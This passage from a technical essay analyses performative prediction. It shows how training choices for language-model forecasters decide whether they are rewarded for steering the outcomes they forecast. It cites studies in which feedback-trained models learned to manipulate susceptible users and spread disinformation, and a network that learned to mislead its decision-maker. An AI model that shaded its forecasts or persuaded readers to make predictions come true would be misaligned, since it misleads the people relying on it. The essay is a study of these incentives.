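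Estimating a slope from noisy data is hard when the forecasts are close together. Suppose the forecaster observes 10,000 campaigns under each of two forecasts near 0.6. If the forecasts are 0.2 apart, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.035. If they are 0.01 apart, it is about 0.69, which is larger than the slope. Spacing the forecasts further apart reduces this noise but makes the straight-line approximation worse when the response is curved. Izzo and colleagues' method also requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be used directly on a large neural network.

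The experiments are all simulations, and the clearest is about pricing. A seller sets prices for five goods. Average demand for each good is about 6.5 units at a price of zero and falls by 1.5 units for each unit increase in price. Repeated gradient descent treats the observed demand as fixed, so it raises every price as long as demand is positive. It settles at prices of about 4.4, where expected demand and revenue are both zero. Performative gradient descent also raises prices for its first 14 updates, while it collects a history, then lowers them and settles near 2.2, where revenue is highest.

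In a simulated spam filter whose spammers adapt their emails to it, performative gradient descent reached a loss about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent did. In a linear regression where the model's coefficient changes the true relationship between the feature and the outcome, its loss was less than a tenth of repeated gradient descent's. The regression result depends on the loss including a penalty for large coefficients. With the constants Izzo and colleagues list, the stable coefficient is about 8 and the optimal one about −0.84. Without the penalty they would be equal, because the model shifts the outcomes without making them less variable. Both models fit the data they produce poorly. The optimal model predicts that the outcome falls as the feature rises, when it actually rises slightly, with a coefficient of 0.26. The stable model's coefficient is about 8 when the true one is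 about 15.

All of this assumes that people respond at once. If donors take several campaigns to adjust, the success rate under today's forecast partly reflects last month's forecast, and comparing success rates under the two forecasts gives the wrong slope. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) extends the method to populations that adapt slowly.

### Fitting the response before optimizing

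Developers can also estimate the whole response first and then optimize on a computer. In the running example, they would publish a range of forecasts, fit a line to the success rates, obtain 0.36 + 0.4p, and calculate that 0.8 minimizes the performative risk. They could then announce 0.8 without having tried it.

Miller and colleagues developed a method for location families, in which deploying a model θ shifts every data point by a linear function of θ. The method deploys a series of random models and estimates the shift by regression. It then deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect unshifted data, and finds the θ that minimizes average loss on those data after adding the shift estimated for that θ. Reaching an excess loss of Δ with d parameters takes on the order of d/Δ samples, compared with d²/Δ² for methods that assume nothing about the response. With ten parameters and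 a target of 0.01, that is roughly a thousand samples instead of a million.

In the simulated bank from the previous section, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples when applicants' influence was weak. A derivative-free search also beat retraining, but had not fully converged after a million samples. When influence was strong, the two-stage method's accuracy fell only slightly, while the derivative-free search achieved nothing useful despite extensive tuning. The comparison favors the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond linearly, exactly as the method assumes.

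In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) studied what happens when the assumed response is wrong. One of their response models is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a share β of outcomes follow the prediction and the rest follow historical data. The running example fits this model, since 60% of campaigns succeed at a rate of 0.6 regardless of the forecast and the other 40% succeed with the probability the forecaster announces. A developer who assumes this form and estimates β correctly arrives at a forecast of 0.8.

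Suppose the developer instead uses the model from Lin and Zrnic's coin-flipping example, f(p) = 0.5 + βp, which wrongly implies that half the campaigns would succeed under a forecast of zero. If the trial forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting β is 0.19, and the optimal forecast under the fitted model is about 0.653. Its performative risk is 0.236, compared with 0.232 at the true optimum, and more data would not close the gap.

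Overestimating the slope does more damage. A developer who knows that 0.6 is accurate but thinks the slope is 0.5 would use f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The estimated performative risk is then 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster predicts success with certainty. That prediction actually scores no better than staying at 0.6.

Lin and Zrnic proved that the excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors. The first is the largest error that the best-fitting response model makes about any candidate's performative risk, and more data does not reduce it. The second comes from limited data and shrinks roughly as 1/√n in the number of samples n. This bound can be loose. For the developer who assumed 0.5 + βp, it is 0.28, while the actual excess is about 0.004.

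They still recommend approximate models because the alternatives learn slowly. Without a response model, the bound on a bandit algorithm's excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/(d + 1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of parameters. With five parameters, reducing this bound tenfold takes a million times as much data, while reducing a response model's sampling error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much. In their simulations, the plug-in method quickly reached almost zero excess risk when the response model was right and leveled off above zero when it was wrong. Retraining also leveled off quickly at a suboptimal loss, while derivative-free search kept improving slowly.

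A response model can also leave out the influence. If developers assume a constant success rate, the fitted response has zero slope, so the influence term is zero. Developers make the same assumption in ordinary supervised learning whenever they treat a dataset as given.

Developers often have only old records to fit, and those may not contain the slope. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe treating the published forecast as one more input when predicting the outcome. This requires records of the forecasts, which must have varied in ways the other inputs do not explain. If the old forecaster was a smooth, deterministic function of a campaign's features, two campaigns with the same features always received the same forecast. The records then cannot generally show whether a campaign succeeded because of its features or because of the forecast. Adding randomness to the published forecasts solves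 this.

### Gradients through a simulator

A simulator of the response makes it easy to include the influence term by accident. Suppose a program calculates how donors react to any forecast. Training software can differentiate the entire calculation, from the model's parameters through the forecast and the simulated success rate to the loss. The chain rule then adds the accuracy term, which comes from the forecast's direct effect on the squared error, to the influence term, which comes from its effect on the simulated donors. At a forecast of 0.6, the derivative is −0.08, so training continues to 0.8. To prevent this, developers have to block the path through the simulated donors, for example with a stop-gradient on the simulated success rate, which makes the derivative at 0.6 zero.

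The second stage of Miller and colleagues' method is an example of this. It minimizes the average of ℓ(z + μθ; θ), where μ is the estimated shift in the data per unit of θ. Because θ appears in both the model and the data, the derivative includes both effects. In their regression experiment, Izzo and colleagues also differentiate through the outcome, which they write as a function of the model plus noise that the model cannot affect.

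The type of output the simulator returns also matters. Gradients can pass through a probability or a continuous quantity such as a price. But if the simulator draws success or failure at random, a tiny change in the forecast almost never changes the draw, so ordinary differentiation misses the influence term even without a stop-gradient. Replacing the random draw with a smooth approximation, a common way to get usable gradients, would restore the influence term.

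Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers with a detailed enough simulation can train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world, and they suggest simple retraining inside the simulation. In the running example, though, retraining in a simulation would end at 0.6, as it does in reality, because each round still treats the simulated outcomes as fixed. Reaching 0.8 requires differentiating through the donors' responses.

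The same applies to a learned world model, a network trained on past data to predict what happens next. It can transmit influence only if it takes the forecast as an input and has learned some effect of the forecast on outcomes, whether real or spurious. A forecaster trained against such a model can learn to steer outcomes before anyone has read any of its forecasts.

### Comparing trial versions by their measured loss

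Derivative-free methods need neither a response model nor a derivative. They try slightly different versions of a model, measure the loss of each and move toward the better ones. The simplest is the two-point estimate. To find the slope of the performative risk at 0.6, the forecaster announces 0.65 for some campaigns and 0.55 for others. The average losses are 0.2365 and 0.2445, so the estimated slope is

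(0.2365 − 0.2445) / 0.1 = −0.08.

This is the full derivative, with the influence term included, though nobody estimated f′ or knew that donors were responding.

If the developers instead score the same two forecasts on a frozen dataset in which 60% of campaigns succeeded, both forecasts have a loss of 0.2425 and the estimated slope is 0. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the loss on the frozen data doesn't reflect the extra donations that the higher forecast would attract.

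Live data alone don't produce the influence term either. Suppose developers publish 0.65 for half of the campaigns and 0.55 for the other half, and the success rates are 62% and 58%. If they score both forecasts on the pooled outcomes, the success rate is 60% and the slope is again 0. A derivative-free method exploits influence only when it scores each trial on the outcomes that trial affected. A stop-gradient cannot remove the influence term from such a method, because the method computes no derivatives.

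The derivative-free method is simple, but its estimates are noisy. In the two-point example, the forecaster needs about 1,500 campaigns under each forecast before the difference in average loss is twice its standard error. With many parameters, the method has to try changes in many directions. Performative gradient descent uses data more efficiently because it calculates the accuracy term directly and compares deployments only to estimate the response.

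Evolution strategies apply the same idea to large models. Developers make copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, score the copies, and move the model's weights toward the changes that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters this way. One task was an arithmetic puzzle in which a program checks the answer. The model's answers cannot change the puzzle, so this task has no influence to learn.

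If developers used an evolution strategy to train a language model to forecast, whether training rewarded influence would depend on who saw the copies' forecasts. If each copy published forecasts for its own set of live questions, copies that made their outcomes more predictable would score better, and the weights would move toward them. If the copies answered questions whose outcomes were already settled, or forecast privately while people saw only the current model's forecasts, the scores would reflect accuracy alone. Publishing the average of the copies' forecasts would also remove most of the influence term, because all the copies would face the same outcomes and a shift in those outcomes would hardly change their scores relative to one another. Population-based training raises the same issue when it selects among whole models.

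The two-point estimate also works for sequences of decisions. In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy changes its environment, as when a recommender system changes its users' habits. Earlier algorithms retrained the policy as if the environment were fixed, and so found only stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, nudge the policy in random directions and evaluate each nudged version in the environment it would produce. The algorithm then shifts the policy in each situation part of the way toward the action with the highest estimated gradient. This is a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves toward an extreme point of the set of allowed policies.

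Their experiment has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy chooses it. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random gets an average reward of ¼ per step, while one that always takes the same action in a given state gets 1. Yet the random policy is stable, because every action has the same reward and consequences in the environment it produces. Retraining that starts from this policy therefore never changes it. Chen and Huang's algorithm does move away from it, because a slightly less random policy gets a higher reward in its own environment. The reward in this example is higher when the policy is more predictable, much as squared error is lower when a forecaster makes events more predictable.

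The algorithm provably reaches a nearly optimal policy if the term rewarding random choice is strong enough relative to the policy's effect on its environment. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated shortfall from the optimum, so a tenfold smaller shortfall requires about ten thousand times as many evaluations. Even in the small experiment, each update used 2,000 evaluations, which is feasible in a simulation but hardly feasible with real users.

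### Searching beyond the nearest low point

Any method that follows a slope can stop at a point that doesn't minimize the performative risk. Miller and colleagues proved that the curvature of this risk is at least γ − 2εβ, under a condition on the response that linear maps like the running example satisfy. In the running example, this bound is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is the exact curvature, so every downhill path leads to the minimum at 0.8. The bound guarantees that the risk is convex only when εβ/γ is at most ½, which is half the limit for retraining.

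Above that limit, downhill steps may lead in opposite directions depending on the starting point. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, performative risk is highest at 0.5, so a forecaster that follows the full derivative ends at 1 if it starts just above 0.5 and at 0 if it starts just below. Both end points are optimal here, but in less symmetrical problems one can be much worse than the other, and a local search cannot detect this.

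Bandit algorithms deal with this by exploring the whole range of models while trying to limit the extra risk incurred by exploring. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2022 algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that measures this extra risk by performative regret, the total performative risk of the deployed models minus what the performative optimum would have incurred over the same rounds. A forecaster who always announces 0.6 accumulates 0.008 of performative regret per round but, in expectation, none of the external regret from the previous section. One who always announces 0.8 has no performative regret but accumulates 0.0144 of external regret per round.

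The algorithm saves trials by using all the data from each deployment. After publishing 0.6, the forecaster can calculate how any other forecast would have scored on those outcomes. The only unknown is how far the outcomes would have shifted, and a limit on the strength of the influence also limits that. If the slope of f is at most 0.4, a forecast p has a performative risk of at least

0.24 + (p − 0.6)² − 0.4|p − 0.6|.

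For every forecast below 0.2 this is more than 0.24, so the forecaster can rule all of them out after publishing only 0.6.

Without influence, the algorithm's regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Influence adds a term that grows as T to the power (d + 1)/(d + 2), where d measures the problem's dimension and is at most the number of parameters. With d = 10, halving that term's contribution per round takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

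### Whether the optimum is worth reaching

Most researchers in this field treat the performative optimum as the goal and stability as a substitute for it. Izzo and colleagues argue that training should mainly aim for a low loss after deployment, and that stable models can fall far short of this. They are right about their seller, whose loss is negative revenue, because a stable price at which nobody buys earns nothing. A spam filter should likewise anticipate how spammers will adapt. In such cases the loss measures what the deployer wants, so ignoring the influence term is a mistake.

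Steering outcomes can also be the purpose of a prediction. Hospitals predict readmissions and schools predict dropouts in order to prevent them. A method that accounts for responses to its predictions seems better suited to these tasks than one that treats the responses as a nuisance.

But minimizing a prediction loss does not favor raising graduation rates. If a student has an even chance of graduating, the expected squared error of an accurate forecast falls just as much when that chance drops to 20% as when it rises to 80%. A school that wants its model to raise graduation rates has to include graduation in the objective, and the model then chooses interventions rather than just forecasting. Even an objective that is sensible for the deployer can harm others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when people respond to a classifier as perfectly rational agents, the institution's optimal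 rules also maximize social burden, a measure of the hardship the system imposes on the people it judges.

There is little reason to seek the optimum when a forecaster is meant only to inform people, because squared error is then just a means of getting accurate forecasts. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers squared error by about 3%, but donors who read it then overestimate the campaign's chances by 12 percentage points and gain nothing from the lower loss. Finding the optimum also requires publishing inaccurate trial forecasts, which mislead donors too.

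The philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes an appraisal view, on which the influence of predictions is a potential benefit, from a mitigation view, on which it should be counteracted. As Fybish and Susnjak summarize the argument, neither is satisfactory, because the first can let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility and the second can give up benefits. The two views conflict less when different parts of a system do the forecasting and the steering. Developers who have fitted the response 0.36 + 0.4p can solve p = 0.36 + 0.4p and publish 0.6 instead of minimizing performative risk. In the bank example, they could use a fitted response to find all three accurate forecasts, and people could then choose openly among them.

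## Reinforcement learning of forecasters

A language model gives its forecast in words, often after long reasoning. Developers cannot differentiate a score through the random choice of those words, so they usually train the model with reinforcement learning. The model samples an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. The usual reward for forecasters is the negative squared error. This same reward can lead the forecaster in the fundraising example to predict 0.8, 0.6 or a value in between, depending on which outcomes the developers use to score its answers.

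### Why a policy gradient includes the influence term

Let π(p; θ) be the probability density with which a model with parameters θ reports p. Suppose the forecaster publishes each report it samples, and that the event then happens with probability f(p). The reward is r = −(p − y)², which averages −R(p) for a given report, so training maximizes

J(θ) = −∫ π(p; θ) R(p) dp.

The parameters appear only in π. Since the derivative of π is π times the derivative of log π, the slope of J is

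∇J(θ) = E[r ∇ log π(p; θ)].

This is the policy gradient. Developers can estimate it without knowing f, because they observe r and can compute ∇ log π from the model alone.

For a concrete case, let the reports follow a normal distribution with mean m and a standard deviation s small enough to keep nearly all of them between 0 and 1. If training adjusts only m, then ∇ log π is (p − m)/s², and integration by parts turns the expected update into an average slope:

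E[r (p − m)/s²] = −E[R′(p)] = −2(m − f(m)) − f′(m)(1 − 2m).

The last step is exact when f is linear. The expression contains both the accuracy term and the influence term, with their signs reversed because training now maximizes its objective. In the fundraising example, the expression equals 0.32 − 0.4m, which is 0.08 at m = 0.6 and zero at m = 0.8.

Reports a little above 0.6 earn slightly better rewards on average, and the update credits each report with its whole reward, whatever produced it.

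If the report is a plain number, a developer could use the same reports and outcomes but differentiate each score with y held fixed, as in repeated gradient descent, and training would end at 0.6 instead. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, attribute the difference to the order of averaging and differentiating. Averaging the slopes of individual scores leads to a fixed point, while taking the slope of the average score, as a policy gradient does, leads to the performative optimum.

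So does Q-learning, as Treutlein and Hudson also point out. This method estimates a value for each possible report and then chooses the report with the highest value. With a single forecast and no later steps, the value Q(p) is just the average reward for reporting p, and each new reward moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

Q(p) ← Q(p) + α(r − Q(p)),

where α is the step size. A forecaster that tries 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 often enough learns values close to −0.240, −0.234, −0.232 and −0.234, and then reports 0.8. Every one of these estimates is honest, and each update treats the observed reward as a constant, much as supervised learning does. The steering enters only when the forecaster picks the report with the highest value. It also takes patience, since the forecaster needs about 5,500 campaigns under each of 0.6 and 0.8 before the difference in average reward is twice its standard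 error.

### Questions that have already resolved

Most developers don't publish each sampled report and wait. They train on questions whose answers they already have. The recorded outcome is then the same whatever the model says, so a constant success rate q replaces f(p), the slope is zero, and the expected update shrinks to

2(q − m).

The algorithm and the reward haven't changed, but training now ends at q. If the recorded campaigns ran under a public forecast of 0.6, q is 0.6. Q-learning also ends at q, because its values on such records are highest there.

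This removes the reward for steering, but it does not make the forecast accurate after publication. Suppose the records come from campaigns with no public forecast, half of which succeeded. The model learns to report 0.5, and once donors read that, 56% of campaigns succeed. With further rounds of reinforcement learning, each on new records, the forecast approaches 0.6, as it does with repeated supervised retraining.

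Sources disagree somewhat about how a model trained on such records will behave once its answers affect outcomes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) says that a system trained on independently generated labels keeps acting as if its answer had no effect on the label, even where it does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees that historical data give a model no incentive to account for its own influence, but says that its behavior in a world that reacts to it depends on how it generalizes, which the training signal does not determine.

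### One outcome for a whole group of reports

An arrangement between these two cases arises naturally with live questions. Several recent forecasting projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason. The model samples a group of G answers to each question, and the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average reward, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. The update is the average of Aᵢ ∇ log π(pᵢ; θ) over the group. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The derivation below omits this division because it has a separate effect.

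Suppose the model samples G reports about a live campaign. The developers publish one of them, chosen at random, and score the whole group on the single outcome that follows. Write each report as pᵢ = m + xᵢ, where the xᵢ are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let pⱼ be the published report. Expanding the square gives

rᵢ = −(m − y)² − 2(m − y)xᵢ − xᵢ².

The first part, −(m − y)², is identical for every report in the group. It is also where influence would show up, because a published report that makes the outcome more predictable raises the average of this part. Subtracting the group mean cancels it:

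Aᵢ = 2(y − m)(xᵢ − x̄) − (xᵢ² − a),

where x̄ is the group's average of the xᵢ and a is its average of the xᵢ². Multiplying by xᵢ/s² and averaging over the group, the update to m becomes

[2(y − m)V − T]/s².

Here V = a − x̄² is the variance of the reports within the group, and T is the average of xᵢ³ minus a times x̄.

The rest follows from symmetry. Reversing the sign of every xᵢ reverses the sign of T, and a normal distribution makes both versions equally likely, so T averages zero. V averages s²(1 − 1/G). The outcome does still respond to the published report, since for given reports y averages f(m) + f′(m)xⱼ. But the product xⱼV also changes sign when all the xᵢ do, so the part containing f′(m) averages zero too. That leaves

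expected update = (1 − 1/G) · 2(f(m) − m).

This update is just the accuracy term, slightly reduced, and training moves toward 0.6. The result is exact when reports are normally distributed and the outcome map is linear. With a curved map or a skewed distribution of reports, it is approximate, and the error shrinks as the reports get closer together.

For example, suppose the model samples two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8, and the developers publish one or the other with equal chance. The campaign succeeds 64% of the time on average. Scored on that shared outcome, 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.232 and 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.256, so the update favors 0.6. If each forecast had been published for its own campaign and scored on that campaign's outcome, 0.8 would have had the lower expected loss, at 0.232 compared with 0.240 for 0.6. With a shared outcome, any donations that publishing 0.8 attracts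 change the outcome equally for both forecasts.

This may surprise anyone who has learned that subtracting a baseline from the rewards cuts noise without changing where a policy gradient leads. That rule requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, and here the group mean contains an outcome that one of the answers helped to produce. Without the subtraction, the expected update would be

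2(f(m) − m) − f′(m)(1 − 2m)/G,

which keeps the influence term at a weight of 1/G because one report in G was public. With four reports, training would settle at 0.62. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, an older method, usually subtracts a learned estimate of the reward. If that estimate uses no information about the outcome, the influence term stays in.

The term comes back at nearly full strength if every sampled report meets its own reader. Suppose the developers have a simulator of donors and run it once for each report, so that report i gets its own outcome yᵢ. The first part of the reward, −(m − yᵢ)², now differs across the group and no longer cancels. Since yᵢ is 0 or 1, (m − yᵢ)² equals m² + (1 − 2m)yᵢ, and its average changes by f′(m)(1 − 2m) for each unit of xᵢ. The other reports' rewards don't depend on xᵢ at all, so subtracting the group mean only scales the result:

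expected update = (1 − 1/G) · [2(f(m) − m) − f′(m)(1 − 2m)].

This is zero at 0.8. The table collects the cases for the fundraising example.

| What scores the reports | Expected update at 0.6 | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| One report per campaign, published | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Resolved campaigns, 60% successful | 0 | 0.6 |
| Four reports, one shared outcome, group mean subtracted | 0 | 0.6 |
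| Four reports, one shared outcome, nothing subtracted | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Four reports, each with its own simulated outcome | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The real world supplies only one outcome per event, so a group of answers to a real question has to share it, but a simulator can generate a separate outcome for each answer. Developers who replaced real outcomes with a simulated market or audience because the real ones took too long would unintentionally switch from the third row of the table to the last.

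### A source of extreme forecasts that is not influence

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1 even when nobody reads them. When the reports in a group are close together, this standard deviation is about 2|y − m| times that of the reports, where y is the outcome and m is the mean report. Dividing by it removes the size of the error from the update and keeps only its direction, so the forecast moves up after every success and down by the same amount after every failure. On resolved questions, the expected update is then proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the probability of success. If 60% of campaigns succeeded, the forecast climbs past 0.6 toward 1.

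Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the overconfident model reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of zero.

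A drift toward confident forecasts is therefore evidence of steering in a trained forecaster only if the drift occurs when the forecasts can affect outcomes but not when they can't.

### How developers train language-model forecasters

In the recent projects, the outcomes are mostly fixed before the model answers, though the descriptions can suggest otherwise. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions they had already collected, with the final results, from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They also used 100,000 questions with answers that a language model wrote from sources such as news articles. They call the training strictly online because the model sees each question once and in chronological order. For each question, the model saw headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, which could not change the recorded result. They tested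 the model's value to a trader with hypothetical one-share bets at recorded prices, which could not move the market either.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets the model gather its own evidence during training. The model can search the web, read pages and request financial data, while filters remove anything published after the forecast date. The questions are again resolved Polymarket questions, so the eight answers that GRPO samples for each one share an outcome that none of them could affect. The trained model had a squared error of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. The researchers had picked questions on which the market was undecided, and the models could not see the market price, which scored 0.189. Training helped more with calibration, the match between stated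 probabilities and observed frequencies, reducing the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. The largest has 120 billion parameters. It too learned from about 10,000 resolved questions.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, replaced the outcome with a market price. The dataset contains the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, and the reward measures how close the model's probability is to the price at the time of collection. Many of the events were still open, but the price was already recorded, so the influence term is zero here as well. Levy chose prices because single outcomes are noisy. In a preliminary experiment, models solved school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. With a reward based on the true answer,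 about 75% of answers were right after training. When Levy instead treated the true answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model against a weighted coin flip, about 65% were right, which was no better than rewarding correct formatting alone.

An attempt to train models on real resolved outcomes failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to noise. In October 2026 he added that dividing by the standard deviation had probably also weakened these experiments.

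A price is a safe training target only because Levy recorded it before the model predicted it. Prices respond to forecasts more readily than most events do, since traders can act within seconds. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* uses a stock predictor as its example of a corrupted label. If the label is the price after people have traded on the prediction, the predictor has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, such as announcing that the stock will be worthless in a week.

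Two projects trained on events that were still open. In Han and colleagues' system, the model receives 500 questions each evening about events due to resolve the next day and writes four answers to each. The next evening, the system looks up the results, computes the rewards and updates the model with GRPO. It discarded about 36% of the questions because no result was available in time. After eight days, all three models they trained had improved in accuracy, squared error and calibration on a common set of 500 questions.

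This is almost exactly the shared-outcome case, except that the training loop has no step in which anyone reads the forecasts. Reading them would not change many of the events, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F, one of the sample questions. It might change others, such as which words Google will use on its next earnings call, a benchmark question. Even if the developers published one of the four answers each evening, the group comparison would cancel nearly all the credit for that answer's influence.

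*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also uses open questions, but its reward doesn't include the outcomes. A second language model grades how well the forecaster searches, weighs evidence, considers alternatives and justifies its probabilities. The grader has no access to the answer and is instructed not to guess it. Chai and colleagues wanted a faster and less noisy signal than outcomes provide. As a side effect, the model gets no reward for influencing an outcome. It also gets no direct reward for accuracy, so the method depends on the grader's standards being good. If training rewards any influence, it would be influence over the grader.

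| Project | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Reward | Target fixed before the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 10,000 real and 100,000 generated | Negative squared error | Yes | Squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.190, combining seven answers; market 0.151 |
| Levy | 1.5 to 7 billion | 512 | Negative cross-entropy against the market price | Yes | Cross-entropy of the smallest model fell from 1.66 to 0.42; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 |
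| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | 500 a day for eight days | Negative squared error | No | Squared error fell for all three models |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion, 3 billion active at a time | 2,113 | One minus squared error | Yes | Squared error 0.254; Claude Opus 4.5 0.256 |
| Chai and colleagues | 35 billion | 680 | Grades from another model | No, but the reward ignores it | Squared error fell from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench |

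The projects used different test questions, so the scores are not comparable from one row to the next.

### Has a forecaster learned to influence its outcome?

No published experiment appears to show that reinforcement learning has taught a forecaster to influence the real events it forecasts. This is unsurprising and not very reassuring, because none of the five projects rewarded a model for influencing events, and so none tested whether a model would learn to do it.

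A live test could also easily miss it. In the fundraising example, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the expected loss by 0.008. If the forecast had a tenth of that influence on donors (a slope of 0.04) and 0.6 remained the accurate forecast, the optimum would be about 0.604, and moving there would lower the loss by less than 0.00002. A model can learn almost nothing from weak influence on isolated events. The incentive matters when influence is strong, or when one habit, such as shifting every forecast toward the more likely outcome, lowers the loss across many questions.

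The closest demonstration with forecasters is a toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules*, though it did not use reinforcement learning. A small network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker chose an action based on those predictions. The training setup included the influence term by design, differentiating the loss through the decision as well as the prediction. The network learned to steer the decision-maker toward actions with predictable results. Its predictions for the chosen action became more accurate, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the decision-maker's gains leveled off. The effect reinforced itself, because once the network predicted an action badly, it scored better by steering the decision-maker away from that action.

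This confirms that training with an influence term can make a network mislead the person it advises. A policy gradient might not find the same strategy, because it is estimated from sampled rewards, which are far noisier than a derivative through a known decision rule.

The nearest evidence that sampled rewards can teach language models to influence people comes from work on models trained with user feedback. Williams and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the most susceptible users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that compete for an audience. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between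 them. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred, which is in effect a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

The trained models usually beat the originals by a small margin. The largest gain was 7.5 percentage points above an even split, for Qwen's social media posts. In nine of ten combinations of model and harmful behavior, the behavior also became more common, despite instructions to stay truthful. With the second method, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product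 descriptions, and the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

So a language model can learn from sampled rewards to move readers' choices, and can pick up deception that nobody asked for. This evidence applies less strongly to forecasting, for two reasons. The sales models were rewarded only for winning readers over, whereas a forecaster that exaggerates loses reward through the accuracy term. Also, 20 readers judged each pair of the sales models' messages, while a forecaster gets a single yes-or-no result, perhaps months later. A simulated audience for forecasts would remove the second difference.

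The accuracy term is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a language model gives reasons along with its number. Suppose it announces 0.8 and the campaign succeeds 68% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.232. If a more persuasive explanation of the same forecast raises the success rate to 74%, the loss falls to 0.196. That gain of 0.036 is more than four times the gain from moving the number from 0.6 to 0.8. The accuracy term doesn't penalize the more persuasive explanation, since it brings the success rate closer to the announced 0.8. A policy gradient reinforces every word of a well-rewarded answer, so if each answer has its own readers, training will favor the explanation that best persuades them to make the forecast come true.

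## Selection among models by their performance after deployment

Developers usually save copies of a model at different stages of training (checkpoints), try several training settings, and keep whatever performs best. Any process that selects among models, checkpoints or settings by their measured performance is an outer loop, and the ordinary training updates form the inner loop. If the outer loop compares models on outcomes that those models influenced, it can favor models for that influence, even when every inner-loop update treats the outcomes as fixed.

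Suppose training has produced two checkpoints of the fundraising forecaster, one that predicts a 0.6 probability of success and one that predicts 0.8. The developers can score both on stored outcomes, 60% of which were successes, or publish each checkpoint's forecasts for a separate set of live campaigns and score it on those.

| Checkpoint | Loss on stored outcomes | Loss when deployed |
|---|---|---|
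| Announces 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Announces 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.232 |

The stored comparison selects the accurate checkpoint, while the live comparison selects the one that steers. The second checkpoint's training need not have rewarded steering. It may have started from different random weights or stopped early. Retraining from 0.8 raises the live loss in every round, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest live loss will discard every retrained checkpoint.

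A search over hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, can reach the same result without selecting a forecast directly. For example, many training programs let developers weight one class of outcomes more heavily than another. If successes count w times as much as failures, retraining moves the forecast to wf/(wf + 1 − f) instead of the observed frequency f. The forecast settles at 0.6 with w = 1 and at 0.8 with w ≈ 1.88. A search that scores each weight on stored, unweighted outcomes will choose w = 1, while one that scores each weight by live loss will choose w ≈ 1.88. The inner updates contain no influence term in either case, but the weight chosen by live loss makes up for its absence.

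### Hidden incentives and population-based training

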